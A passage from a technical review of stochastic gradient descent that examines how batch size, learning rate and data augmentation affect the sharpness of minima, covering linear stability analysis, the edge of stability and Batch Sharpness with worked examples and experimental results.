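Besides batch size, data augmentation can also make the loss unstable. It replaces training images with altered copies, such as mirror images, which raises the training loss and makes it fluctuate more between batches. Takase, Karakida and Asoh used it to build a schedule that depends on the training losses. For each minibatch, their algorithm first computes the loss on every unaltered image without updating the weights. It then augments only the images whose loss is at least a threshold λ, and updates the weights on the resulting mixture. It augments every image when λ = 0 and none when λ = ∞. The usual choice, λ = 0.1, means augmenting an image unless the network gives the correct label a probability above about 90%. As the network learns, fewer images reach the threshold, so the amount of augmentation falls.

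The main test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a small convolutional network and batches of 100. Each augmented image had independent 50% chances of being flipped horizontally and vertically. Mean accuracy over five runs was 52.78% with self-paced augmentation, 50.19% with every image augmented and 48.47% with no augmentation. The standard errors were between 0.35 and 0.49 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. Each run's score was its best test accuracy across epochs, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat.

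As intended, the variance of the minibatch loss resembled the variance under full augmentation early in training and the variance without augmentation late in training. Takase, Karakida and Asoh expected this change to help the network avoid sharp minima, but acknowledged that it might be only one of several reasons for the gain.

Their own control experiment weakens the explanation. They augmented as many images as the self-paced method did, but chose them at random, and accuracy was only 49.12%, less than a point above no augmentation. The benefit therefore depended on which images the algorithm altered. They took this as evidence for curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples before difficult ones, because self-paced augmentation leaves the easy images easy. At epoch 20, augmenting everything had greatly reduced the number of images with a loss below 0.1, while the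 self-paced method had not reduced it. Altering the hardest images might also unsettle the loss more than altering random ones, but the paper gives no variance curve for the random control, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The results with more training images are also ambiguous. This table gives the accuracy of the same small network with flips:

| CIFAR-10 training images | Self-paced (λ = 0.1) | Augment all | No augmentation |
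|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.87% | 30.84% | 28.52% |
| 500 | 45.09% | 43.84% | 42.23% |
| 1,000 | 52.78% | 50.19% | 48.47% |
| 5,000 | 66.44% | 63.51% | 64.01% |
| 10,000 | 69.86% | 68.10% | 69.28% |
| 50,000 | 77.71% | 77.70% | 78.32% |

On the full set of 50,000 images, the three variance curves hardly differed and the gain vanished. This is consistent with the change in instability causing the gain, but a curriculum should also matter less when examples are plentiful. A larger network on the full set gave mixed results. With flips and crops, self-paced augmentation at λ = 0.01 reached 94.27%, against 91.93% for augmenting everything and 92.19% for no augmentation. With four other kinds of augmentation, self-paced augmentation did worse than no augmentation at every threshold tested.

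A simpler explanation is that the method limits the damage from unsuitable augmentation. Flipping a handwritten digit can turn it into a different digit or into nonsense. With 100 MNIST images, flipping all of them cut accuracy from 84.12% to 74.25%, while the self-paced method reached 85.71%. Randomly rotating 1,000 CIFAR-10 images cut accuracy from 48.47% to 39.33%, while the self-paced method with λ = 1 reached 50.37%. In both cases, most of the method's advantage over full augmentation came from avoiding this drop in accuracy.

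The variance measurements can't show whether an unstable loss leads to a flat minimum, because they mix the effects of sampling and training and track the loss's value rather than the gradient that updates the weights. Takase, Karakida and Asoh also did not measure the sharpness of the final solutions. The study therefore shows that using the loss to choose which samples to augment can help on small datasets, but the link between an unstable loss and a flat minimum remains a conjecture.

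### Batch schedules since 2025

Recent work on image classifiers mostly supports growing the batch. *Both Asymptotic and Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum using Increasing Batch Size* (2025) compares fixed batches of 256 and 4,096 with a growing batch on CIFAR-100. The growing batch had higher test accuracy than both, though the result depended on the learning rate schedule, and accuracy jumped when the batch grew at epochs 30 and 60. The full-batch gradient also became smaller, so better optimisation could explain the gain without any difference in flatness. *Increasing Batch Size Improves Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2025) uses a larger image set, with batches that double every 25 epochs or quadruple every 50. It similarly tracks training loss, gradient size and test accuracy, none of which measures the curvature of the minimum.

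*Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules* (2025) still uses the annealing account. Drawing on the escape theory of Xie and colleagues, it says that training with growing batches first escapes sharp minima and then settles in flat ones. As evidence, it cites another paper's finding that growing batches gave better test results than fixed ones, but a faster optimiser could also produce that result.

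Most of the newer studies concern language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, list GPT-3, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose developers enlarged the batch during training. Their theory explains the practice without sharp or flat minima. It studies linear regression in which SGD sees each example once, and approximates the excess loss on new data at training time t, up to constant factors, by

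t^(−s) + ησ² ∫ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ, integrating over τ from 0 to t, with K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)).

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks faster on easier tasks, which have a larger s. The second is the remaining effect of gradient noise, where b(τ) is the batch size at time τ, σ² is the variance of the label noise and β describes how quickly the curvatures fall off from one direction to the next. With β = 1.5, noise from 99 time units ago counts only about 0.2% as much as present noise. Early noise therefore has little effect on the final loss, and small early batches allow more steps for the same amount of data. On hard tasks, the best schedule keeps the batch small for most of training and enlarges it near the end.

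Experiments agreed with this theory. After a switch from small to large batches, the loss quickly fell to that of a run that had used large batches throughout. Switching late worked better than switching early or keeping the batch size fixed, in models of up to 1.1 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. Noise is only harmful in this theory, because the regression loss has the same curvature everywhere and early noise cannot lead to a flatter region. Yet the theory recommends the same schedule as annealing does, with small batches early and large batches late.

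Other studies recommend increasing the batch size during training for efficiency. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) proposes doubling the batch size whenever it is less than half the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the most data-efficient batch size rises steadily during training. According to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), the best batch schedule depends on the compute budget and the shape of the learning rate schedule, but not on the model's size, its architecture or the optimiser.

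Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured sharpness by tracking the largest Hessian eigenvalues early in the training of models with 93 and 170 million parameters. These eigenvalues were high after the first update and then fell steeply, even with a batch of 7.8 million tokens. The loss curve along a random direction also became wider early on with both large and small batches. The early move from sharp to flat regions therefore did not depend on small batches.

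Later in training, batches of 0.49 million tokens gave wider basins than batches of 7.8 million. Zhou and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between depth and flatness. For example, one basin might have a minimum loss of 0.10 and a Hessian trace of 4,000, and another a minimum loss of 0.12 and a trace of 400. If noise raises the average loss by η/(4b) times the trace, as in the diffusion model when gradient noise matches the Hessian, then the average losses are 0.20 and 0.13 at η/b = 10⁻⁴, which favours the flat basin, and about 0.101 and 0.120 at η/b = 10⁻⁶, which favours the deep one.

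A run that started with small batches and enlarged them late to 7.8 million tokens nearly matched the validation loss of a run that used 7.8 million throughout, while using about a quarter of the tokens. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. On Zhou and colleagues' account, the late increase helps because it deepens the basin, although it also makes the basin somewhat less flat. A stable end to training would then help for reasons that have little to do with flat minima generalising better. Andreyev and Beneventano found that changing the learning rate or batch size mid-run shifts the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so flatness gained with small early batches may be lost when the batch size increases later.

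## Second view: SGD cannot stay in minima that are sharp or uneven across batches

In the diffusion account, the weights stay near any minimum until a chance run of noisy updates carries them over the surrounding barrier. The second view is that SGD cannot stay near some minima at all, however high the barrier, because its updates enlarge any small displacement. Researchers identify these minima with linear stability analysis, which approximates the loss near a minimum as a quadratic and determines whether small displacements shrink or grow.

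### Gradient descent near a minimum

Take one weight at a distance x from a minimum of curvature a. The loss there is ½ax² above the minimum and the slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The displacement shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means a < 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a = 19, the displacement shrinks by a tenth at every step. At a = 21, it grows by a tenth, so a displacement of 0.00001 exceeds 1 after about 121 steps.

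With many weights, the displacement from the minimum splits into components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each step multiplies each component by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so gradient descent is stable only if the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

### SGD near a minimum

Now suppose the model fits every training example at the minimum, so the slope of every example's loss is zero there. Each minibatch loss is then a parabola with the same lowest point but its own curvature a, and each SGD step multiplies the displacement from that point by 1 − ηa, where a is the curvature for that step's batch.

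On average the factor is 1 − ηE[a], as in gradient descent. But this average can be misleading, because large displacements to the left and right cancel. The usual test is whether the mean of the squared displacement grows:

E[x_new²] = E[(1 − ηa)²] x² = (1 − 2ηE[a] + η²E[a²]) x².

The expected squared distance from the minimum does not grow if η ≤ 2E[a]/E[a²], where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature of the loss on a random batch. Since E[a²] is E[a]² plus the variance of the curvature, this limit equals the gradient descent limit 2/E[a] when all batches have the same curvature, and is lower otherwise.

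For example, suppose two training examples have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, which average 2. Gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. The mean squared curvature is E[a²] = (0.04 + 14.44)/2 = 7.24, so SGD with one example per step is stable only up to η = 4/7.24, about 0.55. At η = 0.7, gradient descent multiplies the displacement by −0.4 at every step, while SGD multiplies it by 0.86 or −1.66 at random, and the mean squared displacement grows by 75% per step. If both curvatures are 2, SGD takes the same steps as gradient descent and is stable up to η = 1. The two minima are equally sharp, but at η = 0.7 SGD can stay only in the second.

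Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, used a toy problem with minima at x = 0 and x = 1, whose loss is the average of min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}. At x = 0 both examples have curvature 2, and at x = 1 they have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8 (the paper prints half these values, but its later calculation uses the correct ones). With η = 0.7 and a start very close to x = 1, gradient descent converged to x = 1 and SGD always ended at x = 0.

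Instability also makes escape much faster than diffusion does. If the weight starts 0.00001 from x = 1, its typical displacement grows large enough to leave the valley in about 40 steps. Leaving a valley with a rim twice as high would take only about one more step, because the time depends on the logarithm of the height. In Xie and colleagues' escape formula for diffusion, doubling the height squares the exponential factor in the waiting time.

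### Sharpness and non-uniformity

For many weights, let H_i be the Hessian of example i at the minimum and H their average. Wu, Ma and E measured how much the curvature differs between examples with the matrix Σ, the average of H_i² minus H². They called the square root of its largest eigenvalue the non-uniformity, s. With one weight, s is just the standard deviation of the curvatures, which is 1.8 in the example above. They proved that a minimum is stable for SGD if

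λ_max[(I − ηH)² + η²pΣ] ≤ 1, where p = (N − b)/(b(N − 1)).

The factor p, familiar from the variance of the minibatch loss, is close to 1/b for small batches. Requiring each of the two terms to stay below 1 by itself gives two simpler limits:

sharpness ≤ 2/η and s ≤ 1/(η√p), which is about √b/η.

A higher learning rate tightens the limits on both sharpness and non-uniformity, but a smaller batch tightens only the limit on non-uniformity. Batch size and learning rate therefore have different effects here, whereas in the diffusion model only their ratio matters.

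The simple limits are approximate. A NIPS reviewer of *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018) pointed out that a direction with little average curvature can still be unstable. For instance, with η = 1, a direction with mean curvature 0.1 and p times the variance equal to 0.5 satisfies both limits, yet the mean square displacement along it grows by 31% per step. With many weights, the full condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a minimum that violates it may still be stable.

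Wu, Ma and E tested these limits by training a network to a minimum with gradient descent at η = 0.1, then continuing from there with other settings. They used 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and a corrupted set that added 200 images with random labels. On the corrupted set, the starting minimum had sharpness 19.9, non-uniformity 51.7 and test accuracy 71.44%.

| Continued with | Sharpness limit | Non-uniformity limit | Left the minimum? | Final test accuracy |
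|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, b = 100 | 20 | about 100 | No | 70.90% |
| SGD, η = 0.1, b = 4 | 20 | about 20 | Yes | 72.42% |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | 6.7 | none | Yes | 72.69% |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | 4 | none | Yes | 72.52% |

The limits predicted the outcome in every case. The weights left the minimum within a few iterations, moved to a flatter region and then slowly fitted the data again. This is strong evidence that instability was the cause, since escape by diffusion should be slow. The evidence about generalisation is weaker. Test accuracy rose by about a point on the corrupted set and by less than a point on the clean one, and gradient descent with a higher learning rate gained as much as SGD did on the corrupted set.

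These limits alone do not show that small batches lead to flat minima. Smaller batches do not lower the limit on sharpness, so if all the examples had the same curvature, SGD with any batch size could stay in a minimum of sharpness just under 2/η. Wu, Ma and E made the connection empirically. Across many networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and starting points, they found that non-uniformity was roughly proportional to sharpness, so limiting one also limited the other.

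### Noise that follows the curvature

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, explained why a limit on variation between batches would also limit sharpness under squared loss. Write e_i for the network's error on example i and u_i for the gradient of its output. As before, the gradient of the loss is then e_i u_i, and the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average of u_i u_iᵀ. If the errors are roughly unrelated to the output gradients and the full-batch gradient is small, the covariance C of the individual gradients is

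C ≈ average of e_i² u_i u_iᵀ ≈ 2L × H.

The noise is thus strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and it grows as the loss grows. The approximation is rough, so Wu, Wang and Su measured how well it holds with an alignment factor,

μ = Tr(CH) / (2L‖H‖²),

which equals 1 if C = 2LH exactly. Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The noise in one step adds (η²/2b) Tr(CH) to the expected loss, which equals L × η²μ‖H‖²/b. If η²μ‖H‖²/b is greater than 1, the loss grows exponentially, so a stable minimum must satisfy

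‖H‖ ≤ √(b/μ)/η.

In the example with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, μ is 0.81 and the bound gives η ≤ 0.556, close to the exact limit of 0.552. When both curvatures are 2, there is no gradient noise, so μ = 0 and the bound places no limit on sharpness. The alignment factor μ therefore replaces non-uniformity in this bound, which restricts sharpness only if μ stays well above zero.

When it does, SGD is much more restrictive than gradient descent. With η = 0.1, b = 16 and μ = 1, the Frobenius norm can be at most 40. Gradient descent allows any number of eigenvalues of 20, but SGD allows at most four. Wu (2025) compares the SGD bound on the norm with gradient descent's bound of 2√N/η in the lecture slides *Implicit Bias/Regularization I*. For N = 50,000 training examples and η = 0.1, the gradient descent bound is about 4,500.

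This result depends on the direction of the noise. If noise with the same total variance were spread evenly over m weights, the limit would be Tr(H) ≤ √(mb)/η, which loosens as the network grows because most of the noise falls in flat directions, where it hardly changes the loss. The result also depends on the size of the noise varying with the loss. Noise of a fixed size can raise the expected loss only linearly over time if the learning rate is low enough for gradient descent to be stable.

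Wu, Wang and Su proved that μ is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. For ordinary networks they relied on measurements. In a small convolutional network, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold. In larger networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the final Hessian barely depended on network size, and the bound was close to the measured value in the deeper VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers. The bound was looser for larger batches because its derivation ignores the full-batch part of the update. When Wu, Wang and Su switched from gradient descent to SGD at the same learning rate, the loss grew exponentially and training reached a high-loss region within ten steps.

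### The exact threshold

With many weights, the mean squared distance from the minimum at one step does not determine its value at the next, because the direction of the displacement also matters. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) therefore tracked the whole matrix of second moments, E[xxᵀ], which does determine its own next value, and treated higher moments in the same way. If the k-th moment is stable, then for every weight, the average over examples of the 2k-th power of the output's derivative with respect to that weight is at most 2^k b^(k−1)/η^k. Stability in high moments therefore rules out minima where a few examples have very large output gradients. Ma and Ying used these limits to bound the test error.

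Their condition for the second moment was still an optimisation problem that is hard to solve. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, reduced it to a formula. SGD is stable in mean square if and only if

η ≤ 2/λ_max(A⁺D), where A = ½(H⊗I + I⊗H) and D = (1 − p) H⊗H + p × average of H_i⊗H_i.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. For a network with a million weights these matrices would have a trillion rows, so Mulayoff and Michaeli also derived a simpler necessary condition. For every direction v, a stable minimum must satisfy

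h + p × Var(h_i)/h ≤ 2/η,

where h_i is the curvature of example i along v and h is the average over examples. Along each direction, variation between examples acts as extra curvature, and larger batches shrink it.

A smaller batch never raises the exact threshold. This threshold is the same as for a simple process that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. At b = 32, p is about 1/32. In a large training set where half the examples have curvature 0.2 and half 3.8, the highest stable learning rate is 0.55 at b = 1, 0.83 at b = 4 and 0.98 at b = 32, compared with 1 for gradient descent.

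Mulayoff and Michaeli checked this on a subset of MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. They started from large weights, which put the nearest minimum in the unstable region, and raised the learning rate gradually so that SGD would settle as close as possible to the threshold. At batch sizes 1 and 2, the final sharpness was far below 2/η, but the left side of the condition above, evaluated in the worst direction they found, matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates. At batch sizes of about 32 and above, the final sharpness was almost equal to 2/η, as with gradient descent.

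If this held generally, instability could not explain why Keskar and colleagues found much flatter minima with batches of 256 than with batches of several thousand. But the batch size at which SGD starts to behave like gradient descent depends on how much the examples differ. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves a case where that batch size is much larger. For a single linear neuron, the highest stable learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size until the batch reaches roughly the effective rank of the inputs, the number of directions in which they vary substantially. With 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the highest stable learning rate at batch size b is 2b/(b + 1,001). At b = 32 this is about 0.06, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

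Momentum can widen the difference between the curvature limits for small and large batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that, when batch noise dominates, SGD with momentum β has about the same stability limit as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, the paper's limit on curvature is 0.2/η in this regime, but 3.8/η for very large batches.

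### What the analysis assumes

These thresholds describe minima that fit every example, except in the last part of Mulayoff and Michaeli's work. At other minima, SGD never comes to rest. Mulayoff and Michaeli showed that the same threshold applies there in the curved directions if no example's loss curves downwards. Below this threshold, the weights stay within a finite distance of the minimum in the curved directions, but they can drift in a random walk in flat ones. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) adds a correction for minima that do not fit every example, which depends on the gradient noise and on how fast the curvature changes.

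The analysis also assumes a quadratic loss near the minimum. With cross-entropy, a network that classifies all its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, so the minimum is infinitely far away and the curvature approaches zero. Wu, Ma and E used squared loss in their experiments for this reason, as did Mulayoff and Michaeli. The NIPS reviewer suggested adding a penalty on large weights, which puts the minimum at finite weights. But the gradients of individual examples then generally do not vanish there, which violates the other assumption.

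How long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate depends on the stage of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens. At ten points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and continued training on that. With batches of 64 sequences, an approximation made 80% of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 5.2% of the run. Approximations made in the first 60% of training were that accurate for at most 0.3% of the run. Linear stability therefore describes late training in this model reasonably well, but it is a poor description of early training, when the network may already be settling into a region of the loss landscape.

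Meterez and colleagues also ran the quadratic models with higher and lower learning rates and batch sizes to see which combinations diverged. At small and medium batch sizes, noise between batches set the limit, while at 1,024 sequences training was close to the full-batch limit. This supports the theory's account of batch size. However, they had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise almost every setting diverged after a single spike.

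Mean-square stability can also be too strict, because a few extreme runs can dominate an average. In an example from the same paper, two training examples have curvatures 1 and 3, and η = b = 1. Each step multiplies the displacement by 0 or −2 with equal probability, so the mean square doubles every step. Yet after ten steps, on average 1,023 of every 1,024 runs are exactly at the minimum, and the other is 1,024 times as far away as it started. When curvature varies little between batches, *Stochastic learning flow* puts the sharpness limit for typical runs about as far above 2/η as the mean-square limit is below it. Mulayoff and Michaeli reply that a theory based on typical runs predicts that SGD will settle far beyond the gradient descent limit, which extensive experiments have not found. In the example with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, the two criteria give nearly the same limit on the learning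 rate, 0.55 and 0.56.

Even an exact stability threshold only rules out some minima. It does not determine where the weights go after they leave one, or which of the many stable minima SGD reaches. Ma and Ying note that SGD could keep oscillating around an unstable minimum, beyond the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Wu, Ma and E found that gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST ended at a sharpness of 19.6 when the limit was 20 and 3.9 when it was 4, although flatter minima were available. Stability alone does not explain why training ends so close to the limit, and they suggested that sharp minima may be much more common than flat ones. Later work attributes the pattern to sharpness rising during training until it reaches the edge of stability. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies Batch Sharpness as the quantity that settles at 2/η under SGD.

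## How minibatch curvature limits sharpness during training

Gradient descent often ends at the stability limit because sharpness usually rises until the optimiser becomes unstable, and the instability then keeps sharpness from rising further. With small batches, the instability begins at a lower sharpness than with large ones.

### Progressive sharpening and the break-even point

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. In one run, a small fully connected network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 1/300, low enough that sharpness stayed below the stability limit of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. Cohen and colleagues call this tendency of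 sharpness to rise progressive sharpening.

In larger networks, sharpness can rise several hundredfold. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on all of CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps. At any practical learning rate, sharpness therefore reaches the stability limit at some point during training.

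A two-weight network with output uvx shows why fitting data can raise sharpness. With x = 1, a target of 1 and both weights starting at 0.1, training raises both weights to 1. Because the weights multiply each other, the output becomes more sensitive to a change in either one as they grow. Sharpness dips at first, then climbs to 2, about twice its starting value. Nobody has a general explanation for deep networks, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* still listed the cause as an open question in 2026. The rise is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to fall at the end of training, because the loss flattens once the network assigns high probability to the right answers.

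A year before the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a similar account for SGD. They assumed that sharpness rises for as long as SGD is stable along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction in which the loss curves most. Applying the condition of Wu, Ma and E to that one direction gives the same inequality that Mulayoff and Michaeli later derived for every direction:

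S + pV/S ≤ 2/η,

where S is the sharpness, V is the variance of the curvature across examples and p is again about 1/b. The break-even point is the moment when the left side first reaches 2/η. A higher learning rate lowers the right side and a smaller batch raises the left, so either brings the break-even point sooner, at a lower sharpness. Suppose, for example, that the curvature's standard deviation across examples is five times its mean and η = 0.01. Sharpness can then reach 200 under full-batch training, but only 78 with batches of 16 and 28 with batches of 4.

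Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found a peak sharpness of 211 at η = 0.01 and 26 at η = 0.1. The peak came early, at about 60% training accuracy, and was also lower with smaller batches. These results support the predicted direction of both effects, but not the formula itself. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that there was no evidence that SGD stays at the formula's exact limit after reaching it.

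### The edge of stability

For full-batch gradient descent, the limit is 2/η and experiments can check it directly. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network at η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. If the loss were quadratic, the weights would have diverged once sharpness passed 200. Instead, they oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing swings, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training then recovered. Sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a Transformer trained on text.

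They also tested whether the optimiser or the landscape was stopping the rise in sharpness. Partway through a run at the edge, they cut the learning rate from 1/100 to 1/150, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. Sharpness began to climb at once and stopped at the new limit. Sharper regions had therefore been available, but instability had kept gradient descent out of them. This also explains why gradient descent ended just below the limit in the experiments of Wu, Ma and E.

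### How instability lowers sharpness

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show why the weights fail to diverge. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) adds the cubic term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how curvature changes with position. The analysis starts from a point where sharpness equals 2/η. Let x be the displacement of the weights from that point along the top eigenvector u, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. The sharpening rate α is minus the dot product of the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness, and it measures how fast sharpness grows as the weights descend the loss. The stabilising strength β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. Training then goes through a cycle of four stages.

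1. While x is small, every step raises sharpness by ηα.
2. Once sharpness passes 2/η, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy). The weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and land farther out each time.
3. The swings start to push sharpness down. At a distance x on either side of the valley floor, the loss is higher by about ½Sx², so descending the loss now also means moving towards smaller S. Sharpness changes by η(α − ½βx²) per step, and it falls once |x| exceeds √(2α/β).
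4. When sharpness drops below 2/η, y becomes negative and the swings shrink. Progressive sharpening then takes over again.

With η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 1,000,000, sharpness rises by 0.5 per step and starts to fall when the swings exceed 0.01. From an initial displacement of 0.0001, this takes about 45 steps, by which time sharpness is a little over 220. The swings add x²/η to the loss. This added loss is only 0.01 at that point, but it grows to more than 0.1 before sharpness returns to 200, producing the spike in the loss curve.

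Damian and colleagues prove that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness S at or below 2/η. This explains the slow overall fall in the loss, because the constraint blocks movement in only a couple of directions. In tests with squared loss, their equations closely matched the loss and sharpness of two small image classifiers and a two-layer Transformer. After a few cycles, the oscillation usually settled at a constant size.

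The theory assumes progressive sharpening and covers only one unstable direction. In real networks, the next few eigenvalues also rise to 2/η, one after another, and the motion becomes much more chaotic. The mechanism is therefore convincing for the first part of the edge of stability and plausible but unproved for the rest.

### Batch Sharpness

Under SGD, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and it levels off lower with smaller batches. Gradient descent would be stable at that sharpness, so its stability limit cannot explain why sharpness stops rising. Cohen and colleagues saw that SGD somehow adapts to its learning rate and batch size, but they could not predict where sharpness would level off.

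Andreyev and Beneventano credit Lee and Jang (2023) with showing that, at the edge of stability, the quantity that settles at 2/η is the curvature along the gradient, ∇LᵀH∇L/|∇L|². This equals the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector, and Lee and Jang suggested that the largest eigenvalue was the wrong thing to measure. For SGD, they introduced interaction-aware sharpness, which accounts for how minibatch gradients are distributed, and used it to describe when SGD begins to oscillate.

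Andreyev and Beneventano replaced the full-batch Hessian as well as the full-batch gradient. With g_B for the gradient and H_B for the Hessian of the loss on batch B, they define

Batch Sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²],

where E is the average over random batches. If the minibatch loss is quadratic, an SGD step changes it by −η|g_B|² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B. The average of this change over batches is zero exactly when Batch Sharpness is 2/η. Above that value, a typical step overshoots so far that it raises the loss on the same batch that produced it.

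Batch Sharpness can be much higher than ordinary sharpness. In the one-weight example with two training examples of curvature 0.2 and 3.8, the full-batch curvature is 2, but Batch Sharpness at batch size 1 is 3.79. The example with the higher curvature also has the larger gradient, so it dominates both of the averages that define Batch Sharpness.

Later papers, including the one on momentum, instead compute the ratio for each batch and then average the ratios. In this example that gives 2, since every batch has equal weight. The two definitions agree only if batches with large gradients have about the same curvature as the others, so measurements from different papers are not strictly comparable.

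### Oscillation from noise and from curvature

SGD oscillates even in flat regions, so an oscillating loss does not prove that curvature is limiting training. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore distinguish oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature. In the earlier example with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², SGD keeps oscillating even though both losses have the same curvature. Raising the learning rate η widens the oscillation, but the weights settle into the wider range as long as η is below 2. The diffusion model describes this noise-driven oscillation inside a valley.

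In curvature-driven oscillation, steps overshoot because the curvature is too high for the learning rate. If an experimenter then raises the learning rate, the weights undergo a catapult, a short run of overshooting steps that raises the loss and usually ends in a flatter region.

The ratio E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]/|∇L|², which is similar to Batch Sharpness, is near 2/η whenever the full-batch loss has roughly stopped changing, however flat the region is. At that point, the decrease in loss expected from the gradient alone, η|∇L|², must balance the increase from curvature, ½η² E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]. Andreyev and Beneventano found this ratio near 2/η through most of training, even while sharpness was still rising. Batch Sharpness reached 2/η later, and changes of settings led to catapults only after that. This is good evidence that Batch Sharpness indicates the oscillation that matters for curvature.

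They also proved that if sharpness is at most 2/η but Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η, the expected squared size of the minibatch gradient grows exponentially, and the weights leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. SGD can therefore be unstable at a point where gradient descent would be stable.

The margin can matter at high learning rates. With curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8, Batch Sharpness equals 2/η at η = 0.53, while the exact linear stability limit is 0.55. The theorem also does not explain why training arrives at this threshold, so the evidence that it does is experimental.

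### Changing the settings mid-run

The main experiments used a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a small residual network, all trained with squared loss on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size, this level approached the full-batch value.

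A plateau could have other causes, so Andreyev and Beneventano also changed the settings partway through training, this time with 32,000 images. When they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size, the loss spiked, Batch Sharpness settled back near 2/η for the new learning rate, and ordinary sharpness fell. Ordinary sharpness had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η before the change, so if it were the limiting quantity, the change should have had no such effect. The batch-size test is especially clear because changing the batch size leaves the full-batch loss and its Hessian unchanged.

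Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening, which continued until Batch Sharpness was back at the threshold. Ordinary sharpness rose too, but after a cut in the learning rate it stopped below the level it would have reached with the lower rate from the start. Some of the flatness from an early phase with a high learning rate can therefore survive a later cut. Batch Sharpness alone cannot predict the final sharpness, which also depends on the path training took.

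Catapults also happen without any change in settings, when SGD draws several batches in a row with unusually high curvature. Batch Sharpness then spikes and drops, and sharpening starts again. This does not establish whether such spikes lower test error.

These results are strong within the narrow range of cases they cover. Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classification, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They mostly kept the learning rate constant and left out momentum and Adam.

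### SGD compared with noisy gradient descent

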